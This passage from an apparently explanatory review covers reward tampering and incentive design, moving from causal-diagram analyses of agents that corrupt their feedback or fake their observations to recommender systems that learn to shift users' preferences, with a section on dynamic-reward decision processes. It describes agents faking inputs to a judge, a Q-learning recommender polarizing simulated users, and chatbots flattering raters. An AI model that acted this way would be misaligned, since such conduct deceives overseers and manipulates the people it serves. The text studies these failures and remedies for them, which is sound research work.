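|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1 | 1 |
| The fool | 2 | 0 |

If the agent asks the expert, it brings in each object only if the user wants it, which is half the time. If it asks the fool, it always brings in both, so a standard agent asks the fool.

Making the agent TI-considering doesn't solve this. In a variant where the expert and the fool both chase the agent, it first runs from both, because feedback from either would change its θ. After one of them catches it, it runs only from the other.

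Given the same assumptions as before, a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the feedback. It has no incentive to look for good feedback either, and may wander until it happens to meet somebody. Designers who use it must make correct feedback much more likely than misleading feedback. They must also train the reward model well enough, and early enough, to reject any plan that would take control away from the user. Otherwise the agent might remove the user's ability to respond as a side effect of another plan.

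Direct learning, the uninfluenceable approach behind CIRL, changes the diagram more thoroughly. The user's true reward parameter, θ\*, has an arrow to every reward, while the feedback has none. Feedback matters only because the agent sees it before acting, so any incentive to influence it is an incentive to make it more informative. Bayesian updating gives the same result in a formula. For any policy π,

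E[P(θ\* | all states and feedback) | π] = P(θ\*)

The agent's later belief about θ\* will, on average, equal its current belief, so it can't plan to push its own estimate in a chosen direction. In the small example, an agent that knows how the fool behaves learns nothing from the fool's answer and expects 0 from asking. It expects 1 from asking the expert, so it chooses the expert.

Everitt and colleagues claim that direct learning gives the agent no incentive to tamper with feedback, provided its likelihood model is correct. The agent cannot learn this model from experience, because θ\* never appears in its data, so the designers have to specify it. If they give the expert and the fool equal credibility, the agent may ask both and average the answers. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the likelihood model, so that it won't resist when someone corrects the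 model.

The diagram for counterfactual reward is a twin network, with one copy of the variables for what actually happens and another for what would have happened under a safe policy. The rewards depend on the actual states and the counterfactual feedback. To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states and feedback the plan would produce and uses them to infer θ\*. It then predicts the feedback the safe policy would have received, runs that feedback through the naive reward model, and uses the resulting reward function to score the states it predicted for the plan.

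Suppose the safe policy explores only the left half of the grid, where the agent could meet the expert but not the fool. Then the reward depends on the expert's answer, no matter whom the agent actually visits. The actual feedback affects reward only through what the agent learns and does, so the agent again has no incentive to tamper with it. The reward model can be naive because its feedback comes only from a policy the designers trust. This also makes the method less sensitive than direct learning to some errors in the assumed link between feedback and θ\*.

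If their models are right, both agents also have an incentive to keep the user able to give feedback, which a TI-ignoring agent lacks. Because they expect to learn more about what they should maximize, they have a reason to be careful with irreversible steps. Neither agent evaluates the future with a fixed θ, but Everitt and colleagues still see this as current-reward-function optimization at a higher level, because each agent judges future feedback by its current method of interpreting feedback, so neither has a reason to tamper with that method.

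### Faking the input

An agent can leave its reward function untouched and still gain reward by giving it false input. In another version of the grid, the agent and its reward function both receive a view of only the nine tiles around the agent. Two special tiles add a fake rock or a fake diamond to this view. The agent can cover its view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area, where the reward function registers nine diamonds. Because the fake diamonds block its view, the agent benefits from memorizing the route first. Everitt and colleagues also cite a real case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that the object only looked grasped to the person judging.

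Let θ^O stand for whatever determines how the world appears to the reward function, and O for the resulting observation. The path is

A₁ → θ^O₂ → O₂ → R₂

Current-reward-function optimization doesn't remove the incentive to show the reward function a fake picture, because the picture leaves θ unchanged. An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, as Ring and Orseau's agents sometimes did. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent no longer has that reason.

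Belief-based rewards, a version of Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a model of the world, do remove the direct path from observations to reward. The agent applies the reward function to the states it believes its actions will bring about. An observation can improve those beliefs, but it doesn't put a diamond in the goal area, so taping up pictures has no value. The remaining paths all go through the agent's own later actions, so its only incentive regarding observations is to get better information.

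Designers again have to match what they care about to a model that the agent has learned and may keep changing. The reward function has to pick out beliefs about diamonds, not beliefs about pictures of diamonds. The agent must also score future states using its *present* beliefs about them. If it scored each future step by what it would believe at that step, it would have a reason to deceive its later self.

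Everitt and colleagues consider these remedies compatible, so a designer could combine one against changes to the reward function with another against faked inputs. They present the combination as a set of design principles and leave practical algorithms to later work.

### What the analysis leaves out

Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have one intended task, which stays the same even if θ is mistaken, corrupted or incomplete. The expert in the grid can give correct answers only because there is a fact about whether the user likes rocks. If the user came to like rocks halfway through, the analysis would not determine which answer was correct.

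They also model an agent that learns and acts in one continuous phase. Many systems are instead trained first and then deployed with fixed parameters, and an incentive that exists during training may not produce the same behavior after deployment.

The analysis also leaves out side effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over X only if changing X is a means to utility. *Agent Incentives* points out that every optimal policy might change X in the same way as a by-product, and there would still be no incentive under the definition. For example, the TI-ignoring agent flips its reward tiles when it walks over them, even though it has no incentive to flip them.

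The diagrams also do not show which changes to θ count as tampering. As with a standard MDP, the designers have to state the conditions under which they meant θ to change, because the diagram has an arrow from an action to θ both when the agent walks past the user and when it flips a tile.

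## From reward code to users' opinions: recommender systems, 2020 to 2022

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, and its reward usually comes from clicks or viewing time. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups applied the analysis of reward tampering to such systems. Here the system could influence a user's opinions instead of a number on a floor tile, and no designer had specified what those opinions should be.

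### Posts, opinions and clicks

*Agent Incentives* contains the basic diagram. The system has a model of the user's original opinions and decides which posts to show. The arrows are:

- original opinions → model of the user → posts (the last arrow is an information link)
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

By the path rule, the system can have an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions, because the posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. It has none on the original opinions, since no post can change what the user thought beforehand. The designers want the system to get clicks by matching posts to users' interests, but it may also get them by stirring up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

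Suppose the system has two posts to show a user who clicks on 50% of gardening posts and 30% of political posts. Seeing one political post agitates her enough to raise her chance of clicking on the next one to 90%.

| Posts | Expected clicks | Clicks predicted from her original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| gardening, gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| politics, politics | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

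The last column shows the redesign that *Agent Incentives* proposes. The system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so changing the user's opinions does not increase its reward. It still has an incentive to show her posts she would like.

The model must predict the clicks of the original user. If it takes the posts she has already seen as input and is trained on ordinary browsing records, it will predict a high click rate for a political post that follows another. The predicted total for two political posts then rises back to 1.2. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

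*Discovering Agents* (2022) casts some doubt on this redesign. The paper looks for agents by testing how a system's behavior adapts when the consequences of its actions change. On one plausible reading, the recommender would still adapt if people began to respond differently to its posts, which the paper treats as a sign of goal-directed influence. Whether the redesign works depends on where the user model came from. For example, if a company keeps refitting the model to new clicks, posts can again affect the score by changing users' opinions.

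### Hidden incentives

A system can have an incentive without learning to act on it. Many recommenders are myopic: their training rewards only the next click, not making later clicks easier to get. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked what could lead such a system to learn to influence later clicks anyway. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behavior. For example, a recommender can change which users come back or what they like. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to pursue it more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

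They first tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −1/2. But an agent that maximizes only its present reward should always defect, and agents with ordinary myopic training did.

Then the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A habitual cooperator outscores a habitual defector in these comparisons because it is benefiting from its own previous move. Cooperation often spread through large populations, even though each learner's own training still rewarded only the present step. Q-learning without this selection also led to cooperation most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only from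 a specially chosen starting point.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a recommender that showed ten types of article to ten types of user. Users from types more loyal to the platform arrived more often. Each article shown made that type of user more interested in its topic, and loyalty grew with the user's interest in the article. These effects were built into the simulation, so some shift was bound to occur. To test whether selection would increase that shift, the researchers ran 20 trials with a population of 20 recommenders, copying the most accurate ones every ten steps, and compared them with matched trials without copying.

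Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the user base and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. In many runs, a single type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps. Greater accuracy alone might cause more shift, so the researchers also compared systems at equal accuracy. In that comparison, selection increased the shift above 60% accuracy and reduced it below that level, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the incentive.

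As a remedy, the researchers tried context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. In the dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, although it still reached 20% in one setting. Context swapping failed for the recommenders because their user populations grew apart and came to need different recommendations.

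### User tampering

Reinforcement learning removes the protection of myopia altogether, because it rewards a system for the later effects of its actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied what such a recommender learns to do to its users. In their diagram, θ stands for the interests behind a user's behavior, which the system never observes directly. The state S records recent clicks, and the troublesome path is

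A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → reward

They call user tampering learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences, θ. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. This comparison is impossible with real users but easy to describe in a simulation.

Everitt and colleagues had described manipulation by social media algorithms as possible reward tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, because the manipulation changes the user who produces the clicks, while the recommender's reward function still counts clicks as it did before. They call this transition tampering, because θ helps determine the next state.

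Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that TI-considering agents, direct learning and counterfactual rewards offer no ready solution. They read these remedies as assuming that θ, here the user's interests, does not directly affect the next state (the privacy condition), whereas a recommender can learn those interests only because they show up in clicks. They see more promise in the TI-ignoring approach, in which a frozen model of the user supplies the reward, but object that a user who took up politics of her own accord would still see little of it. Their division between the approaches is debatable, because Everitt and colleagues needed the privacy condition chiefly for TI-ignoring agents.

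Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 on the others. Each article from the opposing side multiplies the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 0.75. They based this effect on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

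Tampering can produce many more clicks in such a world. If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing articles would bring the strong left user to the limit. The expected number of clicks would then be 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95, compared with 30 × 0.4 = 12 if the recommender showed only left-wing articles and the user never changed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five users, from strong left to strong right, and ran 10,000 test episodes with each. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of an episode learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mostly showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used neither sequence on the centrist, whose preferences it could not change. It used the same strategy on users it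 had not been trained on, and retraining kept producing that strategy.

A much cruder recommender got similar rewards. It chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that the harmful strategy was unnecessary. But the comparison is imperfect, since the random phase also polarized users a little by accident.

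### Penalizing departures from a baseline

Designers could also measure how a recommender changes preferences and penalize it for those changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this before deployment. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer them from the lists of items users had seen and the choices users had made. The network was trained to infer preferences that made the actual choices likely, under an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. It can then simulate a user's reaction to a new recommender one step at a time, adding each simulated choice to the history before predicting the next.

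Carroll and colleagues did not try to define good preferences. They listed "safe shifts", changes they trusted not to be especially harmful, and penalized departures from them. One candidate was no change at all. Another was the "natural" shift, ideally the one an all-knowing user with access to all content would undergo, which they approximated by the effect of a random recommender. If x_t is the item the user chooses and u_t her preferences, the value of the item is the product x_t · u_t. With equal weights, the penalized objective is the expected total of

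x_t · u_t + x_t · u_0 + x_t · u_t^random

The three terms score the same item by the user's preferences at that step, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. The objective averages over three of the competing answers about which θ should count.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that they expect the system to satisfy. In some regions of preference space, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The averages over 1,000 users were:

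| Recommender | By preferences at each step | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

As expected, recommenders trained on the sum score well on it. The second row is more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement by changing users' preferences until they chose things they would originally have found worthless. Recommenders that avoided this got about 30% less engagement.

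Outside a simulation, nobody knows exactly how preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on users simulated by the network. The penalized recommender again scored far higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the network's estimate for the unpenalized recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true value. The network's estimates put the two recommenders in the right order but greatly understated the harm done by the manipulative one.

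The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate would lead to actual manipulation. They also accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some harmless changes.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, wanted to avoid scoring preferences at all. They call part of the state delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a suitable reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Political views may be subtle because people disagree about which are better, and a market price may be subtle because the law forbids a trading program to aim at a particular price.

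They divide the state into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which the agent may freely use to earn reward. The objective counts only the effect of an action that does not pass through Z. Let Z_a be the course the delicate variables would take after action a, and Z_ā their course after some default action ā. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of U(a, Z_a), and a path-specific agent the one with the highest expected value of

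U(a, Z_ā)

To compute this, the designers first fix a policy for the agent's later actions. They simulate the default action and record the values of Z at each step. Then they simulate each candidate action, inserting the recorded values wherever the simulation needs Z, and add up the reward. Z can still affect both S and the reward, but in the modified simulation no path leads from the agent's actions to Z, directly or through S, so by the path rule the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

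The designers can get the recorded values in three ways:

- A policy baseline simulates how Z would develop if the agent followed a trusted policy.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how Z tends to develop from its present value.
- A fixed state keeps Z as it is, or as it was at the start.

The click model in *Agent Incentives* is an example of a fixed state. Suppose an election will raise the gardening enthusiast's interest in politics to 0.6 by the second post, even if she sees no political posts. A model of her original opinions predicts 0.3 for politics, so the system shows her gardening twice. With a policy baseline of gardening posts, the expected number of clicks is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for gardening followed by politics, and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 for politics twice. The system therefore follows her new interest but has no incentive to increase it.

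Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier remedies fit this scheme. Current-reward-function optimization holds the reward function fixed, and counterfactual reward uses a policy baseline. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as the default but draws a separate action from it.

Experiments on real users cannot determine the path-specific effect, except for effects within a single step, because the same user's clicks would have to respond to one post while her preferences responded to another. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions, and they must know which variables affect which. Psychological states are also hard to observe.

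In the paper's first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way.

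If the agent instead acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short path, because its next calculation starts from the person's new position. This agent's ordinary reward averages 1.43. Including a penalty of 11 for each push, which the agent never sees, lowers the average to 0.9, compared with −1 for the standard agent. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. But the objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

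In the second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the recommender simulation of Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they considered it acceptable for a platform to win users by serving them well. Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The user base changed about as fast as before, as intended. Context swapping slowed learning, which at first made it seem to reduce the change in preferences. Later it improved accuracy and caused preferences to change more.

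### Why preferences still drift

The path-specific recommenders reduced the drift in preferences but did not stop it, and even a completely random recommender caused some drift. The objective removes the arrow from posts to preferences only in the calculation that trains the agent, so every post still affects the simulated user who sees it.

Each time a user sees a post, the simulation adds 0.003 to her interest in its topic, then rescales her interests so that their squares sum to 1. Suppose there are only two topics, and her interest is 0.8 in sport and 0.6 in music. After 300 sports posts, the values are about 0.96 and 0.27. After 300 posts split evenly between the topics, they are about 0.76 and 0.65. An accurate recommender shows mostly sport because she currently prefers it, and her taste narrows as a by-product. If it rereads her preferences before each decision, as the agent by the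 river rereads the person's position, it will then choose posts to suit her narrower taste.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, stability. A delicate variable is stable if actions that don't aim to influence it are unlikely to have bad effects on it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet. Removing the incentive, like the earlier remedies that fit the scheme, makes an agent safe only if the variable is stable. Stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single example can establish.

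They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But they note that the posts that most interest a user with a certain outlook might also be the ones that radicalize her. A recommender designed only to interest her would then choose the same posts as one designed to radicalize her. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* had already warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy.

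Carroll and colleagues' penalty does restrain by-products, because it applies to a shift whatever its cause. But it also gives the system a reason to oppose changes the user might welcome. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the incentive instead, because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

### Evidence from real users

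Simulated users change their preferences because they were programmed to. These experiments could all show what a learning system does when it can influence people, but not whether real recommenders can.

Some of the best evidence suggests that opinions do not change quickly. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on participants' attitudes. This is evidence against simulations in which a few posts are enough to change a person, at least where the posts lead further in one political direction. However, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

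Longer exposure to a real feed did change opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The index covered policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not measurably change.

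Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Andrew Guess and colleagues had also found no political effect when they gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for both results. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts and kept following them afterwards. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ in unmeasured ways from those who hadn't, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

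If the explanation is right, designers cannot switch off a recommender later to find out what someone would have wanted without it, because her earlier choices, made under its influence, continue to determine what she sees. This is a practical problem for any baseline that depends on how preferences would have developed naturally.

The experiment on X shows that a recommender can change opinions, but it did not test whether the algorithm promoted certain posts because changed opinions led to more engagement. The evidence for that part of the theory still comes from simulations. The effect on opinions depends on the platform and the period, and it appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

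People's clicking habits can change lastingly even if their preferences don't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The pattern of exposure, the reallocation of feeds between categories and the differences among users suggested that the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and kept showing them different content. Click totals alone cannot distinguish this from a change in users' preferences. An estimate of preferences has to account for what each person was offered as well as what they chose, as Carroll and colleagues' model does.

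## Human reward as part of the state: dynamic-reward decision processes, 2024

The researchers in each recommender study chose a standard for judging changes in a user, such as her original opinions or those she would have formed with random recommendations, and then worked out how to apply it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the 2024 paper that introduced Alice and her assistant, Carroll and colleagues asked whether any such standard is right. To separate this question from the difficulty of learning about people, they assumed an AI that already knows how a person would evaluate everything in every state of mind, and how each of its actions would change that state of mind. Each of the eight objectives they compared for such an AI either rewarded influence that people might well object to or was so cautious that in many settings the AI's best option was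 to do nothing.

### The definition

A dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters, which here are the cognitive states the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ.

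The next state can depend on θ_t, so the definition drops the privacy assumption that Everitt and colleagues needed for TI-ignoring agents. Each reward function also assigns a reward to every possible step, including steps at which the person would be in a different state of mind. A man who despises conspiracy theories can therefore give a low score to a future in which he believes them and enjoys reading about them.

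Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer from the person in their current cognitive state. Such methods pick up moods, biases and false beliefs along with preferences. For example, they may infer that people prefer clickbait because people click on it. As long as the method can't distinguish appetite from preference, losing interest in breakfast after eating it counts as a change of reward in the model, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that it should.

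Finding a single true reward function behind all these changes would take either a perfect model of human error or feedback from someone in an ideal state of mind, and Carroll and colleagues expect neither to be available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, adds that better information would settle only some cases. If someone is only learning what she likes, an AI can aim at the preferences she would have if she knew more. But if her values drift, or she deliberately changes them, the new values are no better informed than the old ones.

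A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes

E_π[Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

where H is the horizon and the same θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. A θ is reachable if at least one policy gives it a probability above zero.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can either expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score the AI's actions as follows:

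| | Do nothing | Expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to expose him to conspiracy theories, even when he has come to believe them, while influenced Bob wants it always to do so, even when he has stopped believing them. No policy is optimal for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

The designers therefore have to choose a utility function U(ξ), where the trajectory ξ is the full record of states, reward parameters and actions. Real-time reward scores each step by the θ the person has at that step:

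U_RT(ξ) = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI exposes him at every step. Natural Bob scores the first exposure −100, and influenced Bob scores each later one 100.

| Horizon H | Always expose: −100 + 100(H − 1) | Never expose: 10H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the policy that maximizes real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly optimize something close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

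Scoring everything by the person's final θ is even worse. Exposure earns 100 even with a horizon of one, because Bob gives the score after exposure has changed him. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings. The rater judges a response after reading it, so a chatbot can get a higher rating by flattering or persuading the rater.

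Someone who favors real-time reward could accept the result and say that if Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his earlier horror, perhaps the AI should expose him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes one can add up well-being over time, and that a point means the same to both Bobs. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If we divide influenced Bob's scores by 20, so that he gives −5 to inaction and 5 to exposure, he still prefers exposure in every situation, but always exposing him now earns −100 + 5(H − 1), which is less than 10H however large H is.

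Letting natural Bob object more strongly doesn't help. Over ten steps, he could prevent the exposure by scoring it below −800. But influenced Bob could double his own scores in response, and natural Bob would then have to score the exposure even lower. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get the result they want.

### An act that every version rejects

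Real-time reward can also go wrong when there is no disagreement. In another example, the AI can again act, which puts the person in an influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which puts them in their original state.

| | Do nothing | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer that the AI do nothing, so it is clear what the AI should do. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while acting twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI maximizes real-time reward by acting at every step but the last, because that keeps the person in a state where they score everything higher. The child in the study of riggable learning made a similar mistake by asking one parent when asking the other was better for either possible career.

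Carroll and colleagues admit that one could draw the opposite lesson. If the influenced self is much better off, perhaps the AI should bring that self about, whatever the two selves say about its actions. They side with the person's autonomy, since any benefit of being changed should already show up in how the person scores the action that causes the change. Their model can't represent that benefit anywhere else, because its reward functions evaluate actions and states of the world but can't directly express a preference for one θ over another, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes.

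### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob was safe at two steps but not at three. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible reward parameters, θ₀ at the start and θ_Δ after influence. There are finitely many states, and nothing happens by chance. The AI can cause the change to θ_Δ by taking a certain action in a state it can reach, and the person never changes back.

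Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step if the AI follows policy π forever, starting from s and θ. Let s_Δ be the state just after the influence. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s_Δ, θ_Δ) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε, where π′ ranges over the policies that never influence the person, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

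In the proof, the AI can reach s_Δ in a finite number of steps, so the reward it gives up on the way is a fixed loss that doesn't affect the long-run average. After that, it averages over ε more reward per step than any policy that leaves the person alone, so over a long enough horizon its total gain exceeds that loss. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the AI stops, but the same reasoning applies.

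Clickbait is a counterexample to some earlier researchers' conclusion that designers should keep horizons short. Suppose a user who trusts a site scores a clickbait headline 3 and ordinary news 2, but after one piece of clickbait she is disillusioned and scores whatever comes next 0. A recommender that plans one step ahead shows her clickbait. One that plans two steps ahead starts with news, because clickbait first earns 3 + 0 = 3, while news followed by clickbait earns 2 + 3 = 5. If it makes a new two-step plan before every choice, it never shows clickbait. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but they warn that longer horizons could also allow a system to discover how to make viewing addictive.

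A longer horizon thus makes slower kinds of influence possible, gives the AI more time to make up the reward it initially loses by influencing someone, and reveals harm that appears only later. These effects can combine in odd ways. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

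| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

In one example, influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15 and no others. In another, it is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd. Carroll and colleagues don't expect such patterns to be common in practice, but the examples show that neither shorter nor longer horizons are always safer.

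A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube's system picked only the next video, but it did so by predicting how long the user's whole session would last, which depended on what the user would watch afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a predictor on data from its latest version amounts to policy improvement, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning. With accurate enough predictions, the system converges on the policy with the best long-term total. Real platforms also filter and rerank their recommendations, and nobody has established how much that weakens the effect.

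### Putting θ in the state

Carroll and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid a new formalism by making θ part of the state and using one fixed reward function. If this function scores each step by the θ in that step's state, it is the same as real-time reward, and the AI exposes Bob. Otherwise, the designers still have to decide how the function should use θ.

The paper's reduction theorem is that for any DR-MDP and any utility function U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Each state in this MDP contains the entire history up to that point, and the reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it equals U(ξ). Each trajectory's total reward therefore equals its utility in the DR-MDP, so the same policies are optimal.

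The construction works for any choice of U. Suppose Bob is exposed at each of three steps. An MDP built from real-time reward gives a reward of 100 at the end of this history, and one built from natural Bob's scores gives −300. The two MDPs have the same states and transitions but opposite optimal policies. For real-time reward, the state needs to contain only the current θ, not the whole history.

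The DR-MDP notation is useful mainly because the θ in R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) can be one that the person doesn't have at step t. The expression can therefore represent what someone now thinks of being manipulated later and happy about it. Multi-objective MDPs also contain several reward functions, which designers must combine into one before they can call a policy optimal. But the AI's actions in a multi-objective MDP don't affect which objectives apply, whereas in a DR-MDP they determine which reward functions the person will have.

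### What counts as influence

To say that an AI has influenced someone, one needs an account of what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. The sequence of reward parameters under this policy, ξ^θ = (θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}), is the person's *natural reward evolution*. A policy π influences the reward if it changes the probabilities of such sequences:

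P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An objective creates incentives for influence if this holds for every policy that is optimal under it.

This definition counts side effects, which the instrumental control incentives in *Agent Incentives* leave out. Suppose an AI earns reward only for acting as randomly as possible. Its optimal policy ignores the person, but its random actions may still change what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence, because successful optimization will reliably change the person. They chose the broader notion partly because, in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, preferences still drifted after the incentive to change them was gone.

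The older definition, however, covers a case that the newer one leaves out. Suppose an AI that maximizes real-time reward makes one decision about Bob and can only do nothing at the next step. It does best by doing nothing, which earns 10 + 10 = 20. If Bob had become a conspiracy theorist anyway, the total would have been 10 − 100 = −90. The AI has an instrumental control incentive on θ by the test in *Agent Incentives*, and acting on it means leaving Bob alone, but it has no incentive to influence him by the definition of Carroll and colleagues.

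The newer definition also depends heavily on what counts as inaction, which is hard to settle for a recommender because it has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because they expect a site that ranks posts by users' votes to show it by default. They concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a recommender that switched to news would count as influencing the user. Researchers who study real feeds have used several baselines, including posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues still find the concept useful for theory, but they advise particular caution wherever nobody can say what inaction would be.

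### The same numbers with a different story

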